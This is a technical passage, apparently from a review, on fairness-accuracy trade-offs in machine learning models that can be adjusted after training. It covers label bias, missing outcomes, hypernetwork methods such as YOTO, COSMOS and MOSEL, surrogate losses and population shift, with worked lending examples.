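A developer who wants to offer every trade-off needs good estimates for all values of $\lambda$ at once. Fallah and colleagues show that, with high probability, the largest deviation anywhere on the front is at most roughly proportional to

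$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_r}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_b}}$$

where $n_r$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of records from the two groups. With 10,000 red records and 100 blue ones, the sum is 0.110. Another 10,000 red records reduce it only to 0.107, but another 100 blue ones reduce it to 0.081. The bound still holds if the user picks $\lambda$ after looking at the fitted models, which is exactly how someone would use an adjustable model.

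These guarantees are for linear models. Fallah and colleagues find approximately the same effects in logistic regression but don't cover neural networks. Their bound also doesn't include the additional errors a network may make when it uses the same weights for all preferences.

### What if the labels are wrong?

All these methods treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, observe that researchers have closely examined what fairness metrics mean but have paid much less attention to what accuracy means. If the labels are biased, a classifier can lose measured accuracy by making better decisions. *How to be fair?* (2024) therefore calls the fairness-accuracy trade-off false.

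Suppose 50 of 100 people in each group deserve a loan, but the records wrongly mark 20 of the deserving people in group 2 as bad risks. One classifier makes the right decision for everybody, and another copies the records:

| | Measured error | True error | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the records | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The first classifier is truly both more accurate and fairer, but the recorded labels make the bank appear to face a choice between accuracy and fairness. The parity gap is measured correctly because it doesn't depend on the labels, but the equal opportunity gap is not. According to the records, both classifiers approve all the deserving people in both groups, but the one that copies the records actually approves only 30 of the 50 deserving people in group 2, a gap of 0.40.

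Some experimental evidence supports this objection. *ABCFair* (2024) used a dataset on school performance with both biased and unbiased labels. Methods trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off when tested on biased labels, but when they were tested on the unbiased labels, accuracy rose as fairness improved. The methods that did better on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This is one dataset, but if the result is common, rankings based on biased labels could be reversed.

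Wrong labels can also hide growing unfairness. In an experiment on outlining objects in images, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) corrupted labels in CelebA. As corruption rose from 50 to 75 per cent, the measured performance gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that changing positive labels to negative ones in the disadvantaged group harmed fairness considerably more than reducing that group's share of the training data.

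One reply is that fairness constraints can help correct the bias. Blum and Stangl (2019) argue in *Recovering from Biased Data* that when training data misrepresent one group, a constraint can produce a classifier that is more accurate on the true population. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) also found cases in which a company using biased data would benefit from a fair algorithm. On this view, an adjustable model is still useful, but the user has reason to hesitate before choosing the setting with the highest measured accuracy.

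However, fairness can sometimes reduce accuracy. In the bank example at the start, the two groups actually repaid at different rates, so closing the parity gap caused real errors. The effect also depends on where the bias is. In simulations for *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy only slightly when historical bias affected one input and considerably when it affected another. A developer who only suspects bias can't tell which situation applies.

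Missing labels add a separate uncertainty. A bank, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that collecting the missing outcomes can be difficult, expensive or unethical, for example because it might mean leaving patients untreated. If a bank refused 400 of 1,000 applicants, the error rate of a new rule on all 1,000 could lie anywhere in a range 0.40 wide. This is far larger than the sampling margin of 0.030 for 2,000 cases, and Taufiq and colleagues' intervals don't account for it.

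Two rules can still be compared when neither error rate is known. If they make the same decisions about all 400 refused applicants, the missing outcomes affect both error rates equally, and the difference between them depends only on the other 600. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) develops a general method for such comparisons. For error rate and demographic parity, the method tests whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current rule on the front. If none would, it constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

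Researchers can estimate the front itself if they assume that, among people with the same recorded details, those whose outcomes are known are typical of the rest. Each known outcome then stands in for similar people whose outcomes are missing. If the bank approved one in four applicants of a certain type, each approved applicant counts as four. The assumption fails if loan officers also relied on impressions they didn't record, and the method can't help with types of applicant whom the bank always refused. It also doesn't correct outcomes that the bank recorded wrongly. To correct those, researchers need a second, more reliable set of labels, like the one in the school data, which few fairness datasets have.

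## Why do single models fall short of the optimum?

Even if a bank had perfect labels and knew the true optimal front, a single model that covers every trade-off might not reach it. One set of weights has to serve every preference, and the network may lack the capacity to do so. Training also lowers the average loss over preferences instead of the loss at each one. Other problems also affect models trained separately for each trade-off. Surrogate losses don't exactly match the error rate and the fairness gap, some requested trade-offs match no point on the front, and a gap measured on a small group may not carry over to new applicants.

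### Too little capacity

Taufiq and colleagues rely on the proof by Dosovitskiy and Djolonga that a YOTO network with enough capacity can match separately trained ones. Write $L_\lambda$ for the combined loss at setting $\lambda$, $f$ for the single network and $h$ for a network trained for one setting. The single network can never have a lower average loss than the separate ones:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[L_\lambda(f(\cdot,\lambda))\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\lambda\Big[\min_h L_\lambda(h)\Big]$$

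With enough capacity, the single network's lowest possible average loss equals that of the separate networks. If the single network did worse over some range of settings, matching the separate networks there without changing its outputs at other settings would lower its average loss.

The argument fails if the network can't change its behaviour in one range without affecting another. Take the earlier example of a network with a single weight $\theta$ and losses $\theta^2$ and $(1-\theta)^2$, where the best $\theta$ equals the user's weight on the second loss. Suppose users choose a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, but the network has so little capacity that it must use the same $\theta$ for everyone. The table gives each user's weighted loss:

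| Weight on the second loss | Separate models | One model, all three drawn equally often | One model, 80% of draws at 0 and 10% at each other weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

When the draws are equal, the best shared $\theta$ is 0.5, which suits only the user in the middle. When most draws are at 0, the best shared $\theta$ falls to 0.15, and the user at the other end does much worse. Training on an average therefore produces a model that performs worst for the preferences drawn least often.

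Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the capacity assumption is hard to verify in practice. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* repeats the estimate that YOTO needs about twice the width, but that estimate comes from Dosovitskiy and Djolonga's experiments on image generation and compression, so it may not hold for fairness. Doubling the width also quadruples the number of weights between hidden layers. If layers of 60 and 25 units grow to 120 and 50, the number of weights between them rises from 1,500 to 6,000, and the bank has to run the larger network for every decision.

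COSMOS and MOSEL add a preference input but hardly any capacity. Ruchte and Grabocka report results on CelebA that could reflect a shortage of capacity. A network trained only to recognise goatees had an error rate of 2.87 per cent. When COSMOS used the same network for several attributes with equal preferences, the error rate for goatees rose to 3.07 per cent with two attributes, 3.16 per cent with three and 3.53 per cent with four. But the weight on goatees also fell, from a half with two attributes to a quarter with four, so capacity may not be the only cause.

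The remedy is to widen the network or train it on a narrower range of preferences. A wider network might also reduce YOTO's hypervolume deficit against FairBayes, but only an experiment could show by how much.

### Stationary only on average

Enough capacity guarantees that a good solution exists, but training may not find it. Navon and colleagues point out that if a hypernetwork's model is stationary at every preference, the average loss is stationary too, but that the reverse is false. Training can therefore stop at a stationary point of the average loss, even a local minimum, where the models for individual preferences are not locally Pareto optimal.

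This can happen when the best value of a shared weight differs between preferences. In the earlier two-weight example, the losses are $x^2 + 4y^2$ and $4(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2$. Suppose the network must use the same $x$ for everyone but can choose a different $y$ for each preference. Half of the users give the second loss a preference weight of 0.25, and the other half give it 0.75.

| Weight on the second loss | Best separate model $(x, y)$ | Model with shared $x$ |
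|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.57, 0.08) | (0.80, 0.08) |
| 0.75 | (0.92, 0.43) | (0.80, 0.43) |

At $x = 0.80$, the weighted loss has a slope of 0.8 in $x$ for the first group of users and −0.8 for the second. The slopes cancel, so training stops. The average loss is then as low as this network can make it, but the first group's model is dominated. It has losses of 0.66 and 1.01, while a model at (0.75, 0.15) would have losses of 0.65 and 0.97.

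Here the shared weight prevents a better solution. A more flexible network could avoid this problem but might still settle in a poor local minimum. Navon and colleagues infer from their hypernetworks' good results that they avoid such minima in practice. Those results are indirect evidence, since a set of models can have a high hypervolume even if some of them are not at stationary points.

To test any setting, a developer can copy the model for that setting, make all its weights trainable and continue training it for that preference alone. If both losses fall, the original model wasn't Pareto stationary. A bank that has settled on one trade-off can use this extra training to get a better model, although the improved copy is then separate from the original.

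### When the cosine term reverses a weight

COSMOS has an additional problem, because its cosine term can reward a model for getting worse. If $\kappa$ is the strength of that term, $r$ the preference vector and $\ell$ the list of losses, the gradient of the COSMOS objective is a weighted sum of the two losses' gradients, with the weights

$$w = \left(1-\frac{\kappa}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert \ell\rVert}\right) r\ +\ \frac{\kappa\,(r\cdot\ell)}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert \ell\rVert^3}\,\ell$$

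Suppose a user puts 0.9 on error and 0.1 on the gap, and the current losses are 0.2 for error and 0.6 for the gap. Then $r\cdot\ell = 0.24$, $\lVert r\rVert = 0.906$ and $\lVert\ell\rVert = 0.632$. The weights that training actually uses depend on $\kappa$:

| $\kappa$ | Weight on error | Weight on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 1 | −0.46 | 0.55 |
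| 2 | −1.82 | 1.01 |

When $\kappa$ is 1, the weight on error is negative, so training raises the error loss even though this user cares mostly about error. This happens because the cosine is largest when the losses are in the ratio 9 to 1. They are currently in the ratio 1 to 3, and raising the error loss brings them closer to 9 to 1.

A negative weight also changes where training can stop. With $\kappa$ at 1, training stops when −0.46 times the error gradient plus 0.55 times the gap gradient is zero. The error gradient is then 1.2 times the gap gradient, so both point in the same direction. The model isn't Pareto stationary, because a small step in the opposite direction would lower both losses.

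Celik and colleagues prove a general version for preferences that approach (1, 0). Provided the two gradients aren't both zero, a model where COSMOS stops is not Pareto stationary if

$$\kappa > \frac{\lVert \ell\rVert^2}{\lVert \ell\rVert - \ell_1}$$

For losses of 0.2 and 0.6, the limit on $\kappa$ is 0.92, so a $\kappa$ of 1 exceeds it. But a $\kappa$ below the limit isn't necessarily safe, because the proof uses a loose inequality. Under the exact formula, the weight on error turns negative at a $\kappa$ of 0.70 for preferences near (1, 0) and at 0.66 for (0.9, 0.1).

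The formula also shows that neither weight can be negative while $\kappa$ is smaller than $\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert\ell\rVert$. Ruchte and Grabocka used a $\kappa$ of 0.01 for the tabular fairness data. Every wrong decision has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so a model that misclassifies 14 per cent of people, as the best ones on Adult do, has an average loss of at least 0.10. With two objectives, $\lVert r\rVert$ is at least 0.71, so the product is at least 0.07, seven times their $\kappa$. Negative weights are therefore very unlikely to explain any shortfall on that data.

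It is less clear why COSMOS almost failed on FairFace. Celik and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.1 on that dataset, so a weight could turn negative only if $\lVert\ell\rVert$ fell below about 0.14. That might happen when a large network is evaluated on its training photographs, but the theorem alone doesn't show that it caused the near-failure.

A large $\kappa$ does not always produce a poor front. On three sets of overlaid images, Ruchte and Grabocka set it to 2 or 8, and COSMOS had a higher hypervolume than both hypernetworks and *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*. One likely reason is that the losses on these tasks can come close to the requested proportions. Once they match exactly, the cosine term has zero gradient and the weights return to the preference numbers. On fairness data, where many requested proportions are out of reach, a small $\kappa$ is safer, though it gives a narrower front.

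### What MOSEL's theorem leaves proved

Celik and colleagues' Theorem 1 is valid, but it assumes that the same shared weights $\theta$ minimise the combined loss $S$ at every preference, which implies

$$\nabla_\theta S(\theta, \phi;\, r) = 0 \quad \text{for every } r$$

The algorithm uses only one preference per batch. Over many batches, its steps follow the average gradient, and training settles where

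$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_\theta S(\theta, \phi;\, r)\big] = 0$$

The second condition is much weaker than the first. In the two-weight example, $x$ stands for the shared part and $y$ for the preference part. The slopes of 0.8 and −0.8 average to zero, so the example satisfies the second condition but not the first. Neither of its models is Pareto stationary. Drawing more preferences per batch would make the average more precise but wouldn't remove the conflict.

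Using two learning rates doesn't close this gap either. With random preferences, both parts minimise the average of $S$, so an equilibrium of the leader-follower game makes only that average stationary. Navon and colleagues' linear hypernetwork already has this kind of guarantee.

MOSEL's own results suggest that training doesn't reach the solution in the theorem. That solution has to be optimal at every preference that training might draw. A Dirichlet distribution can produce any mixture of two objectives, whatever its parameter, so changing the parameter should make no difference. But for linear MOSEL on COMPAS, changing it turned a wide front into a collapsed one, and relative hypervolume fell from 0.920 to 0.164 even when measured with the training losses. The models in the collapsed front could still be Pareto stationary, since an accurate and unfair model is stationary for a user who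 cares only about accuracy, but they were the wrong models for users who asked for fairness.

Under the theorem, every preference setting gives a Pareto stationary model if some shared weights suit every preference and training finds them along with the matching preference part. Such weights are more likely to exist when the preference part is large, because the shared part can then pass on all the useful information and leave every compromise to the later layers. The theorem doesn't cover the models that training produces when no such weights exist.

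### Surrogates that miss the real gap

A model can be optimal for its surrogate losses and still be dominated on error and fairness. The surrogate that Ruchte and Grabocka used for the equal opportunity gap has two weaknesses. It takes each truly positive applicant's score $x$ relative to the threshold, converts it to

$$t(x) = \tanh(\max(0, x))$$

and compares the results between groups.

The surrogate undercounts people just above the threshold. Suppose each group has four applicants who would repay. In group 1, two score 3 and two score −1, so the bank approves half of them. In group 2, all four score 0.55, so the bank approves them all. The true gap is 0.50, but $t$ averages 0.498 in group 1 and 0.501 in group 2, so the surrogate gap is only 0.003. Multiplying the scores by ten before applying the curve would give a surrogate gap of 0.50.

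The fairness loss also has no gradient that would raise a refused applicant's score, because $t$ is constant at zero below the threshold. It can close the gap only by changing the scores of people who are already approved. Cross-entropy does raise the scores of refused applicants who would repay, but it does so in both groups.

Celik and colleagues used the same type of surrogate when they compared MOSEL with a plain classifier with group thresholds. The table gives the lead of the better version of MOSEL, in relative hypervolume:

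| Dataset | Lead on surrogate losses | Lead on error rate and actual gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.033 | 0.231 |
| COMPAS | 0.049 | −0.077 |
| Default | 0.010 | −0.003 |
| FairFace | 0.190 | 0.026 |

The lead grew on Adult but not on the other datasets, so the errors in the surrogate losses don't consistently favour one method. These losses are a poor guide to which front is better for users.

Surrogate losses can also exaggerate the number of useful options. When Celik and colleagues trained the linear version of MOSEL to recognise two facial attributes in CelebA, about 23 of the 25 models were undominated when judged by the losses, but only about three were when judged by error rate. The effect was smaller for fairness, where the count fell from 23 to 21 on Adult and from 14 to 11 on FairFace.

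A steeper surrogate reduces the mismatch. A bank can also measure the error rate and the gap at many settings on held-out data, discard the dominated settings and label the rest with their measured values. This takes very little compute because it needs no further training. But it can't recover good models that the network never learned because it was trained on the surrogate.

### Requests that match no model

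A single model learns from preferences drawn during training, many of which may be of little use. When a preference vector specifies a ratio between the losses, model A fits (0.67, 0.33) and model C fits (0.09, 0.91). Suppose a continuous front runs from A to C. Only preferences whose first number is between 0.09 and 0.67 then match a point on the front. If training draws all preferences equally often, 42 per cent of the draws match no point on it. With Navon and colleagues' Dirichlet parameter of 0.2, the share would be 78 per cent.

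With linear scalarization, many preferences share the same best model. If A, B and C are the only models, a user could move the preference setting across more than half its range and still get the same model.

A single network may also get few training updates in the useful part of the range. Ruchte and Grabocka trained on 70 per cent of Adult's 48,842 rows, in batches of 256, for 50 passes through the data, or about 6,700 updates. With their Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, only about 430 of these updates use a preference between 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a separate model would use all 6,700 for its own trade-off. Updates for other preferences partly make up for this by improving the shared weights.

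Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Preference Sampling for Pareto Front Learning*, adjust the draws to the front as training proceeds. After each pass through the data, their method does the following:

1. Collect the losses that the network produced for each preference drawn during the pass.
2. Keep the most useful results. These are the least dominated ones, and among equals, those farthest from their neighbours.
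3. Divide each remaining list of losses by its total, which turns it into a direction comparable with a preference vector.
4. Fit a new distribution to these directions and draw the next pass's preferences from it.

The new distribution is a mixture of several Dirichlet distributions, so it can have several peaks and concentrate on two separate pieces of a front while mostly skipping the space between them. To estimate its parameters, the program repeatedly proposes random values and usually keeps those that fit the selected directions better than the previous ones. It then averages the second half of the resulting sequence.

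The published pseudocode divides each result's numbers by their total before it checks for dominated results. Each result's numbers then sum to one, so a lower number in one place requires a higher number in another, and no result can dominate another. Taken literally, the pseudocode would select results only by their distance from one another.

Ye and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier ones on five artificial problems and three sets of overlaid images, none of which concerned fairness. The method could also reinforce early mistakes. If the network has learned one region badly, its models there are dominated, so the method draws fewer preferences from that region and the network has less chance to improve there.

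A developer who keeps a fixed distribution has to balance two risks. Celik and colleagues note that with a very low parameter, training alternates between updates for one objective at a time. With a high one, the front shrinks towards the middle, and hypervolume may not reflect this. On a task with two overlaid clothing images, they raised the parameter from 0.5 to 1.2 for the smooth Chebyshev version. Between the two extreme settings, the error rate on the first item had ranged from 17.2 to 25.8 per cent, but now ranged only from 17.4 to 21.8 per cent. This roughly halved the choice available to users, yet the relative hypervolume barely changed, from 0.678 to 0.676.

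### Small groups and new populations

A front that looks good on a bank's records may not hold for its next applicants. Even during training, small groups make the fairness gap hard to measure. Suppose a batch contains 40 people who would repay from group 1 and 10 from group 2, and the classifier approves each of them with a probability of 0.5. The true equal opportunity gap is zero, but the measured gap in such a batch averages about 0.14 by chance. Penalising the absolute gap in every batch therefore partly penalises noise. Larger batches reduce this noise, as does averaging over recent batches, which is one reason CPT smooths its gradients.

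Developers then choose among models using limited data. Ruchte and Grabocka, and later Celik and colleagues, stopped training when hypervolume was best on a validation set of 10 per cent of the data, which is about 617 of the 6,172 people in COMPAS. Hoeffding's inequality gives an accuracy margin of 0.055 for a sample that size, and the margin for a gap between groups is wider. A bank that picks the setting with the smallest measured gap tends to get one whose gap was small partly by chance, so it should measure that setting again on fresh records.

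More records from the same population reduce these errors but don't help if the population changes. Taufiq and colleagues' confidence intervals, for example, hold only for new samples from the population that supplied the calibration data.

The earlier bank with strong and weak applicants shows what a change can do. Group 1 has 60 strong and 40 weak applicants, and group 2 has the reverse. The bank closes the parity gap by approving all strong applicants and a random third of the weak applicants in group 2, with an error rate of 0.21. Later, group 2 has 50 strong and 50 weak applicants:

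| Rule for weak applicants in group 2 | Error rate | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a third, as before | 0.195 | 0.067 |
| Approve a fifth | 0.175 | 0 |

The old rule now favours group 2, and the new rule dominates it. The model has not changed and its error rate has fallen, so a bank that monitors only accuracy would see no reason to act.

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests whether a learned fairness front holds in a different population. Researchers could test this with census data by training on one year or state and evaluating the front on another.

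If the bank measures the front again and finds that its setting is no longer a good one, an adjustable model lets it switch to a better setting without retraining, provided the model still offers one. The bank needs only its recent decisions and the applicants' groups to measure the parity gap. To measure the error rate or the equal opportunity gap, it also has to wait until borrowers repay or default, and by then the population may have changed again.
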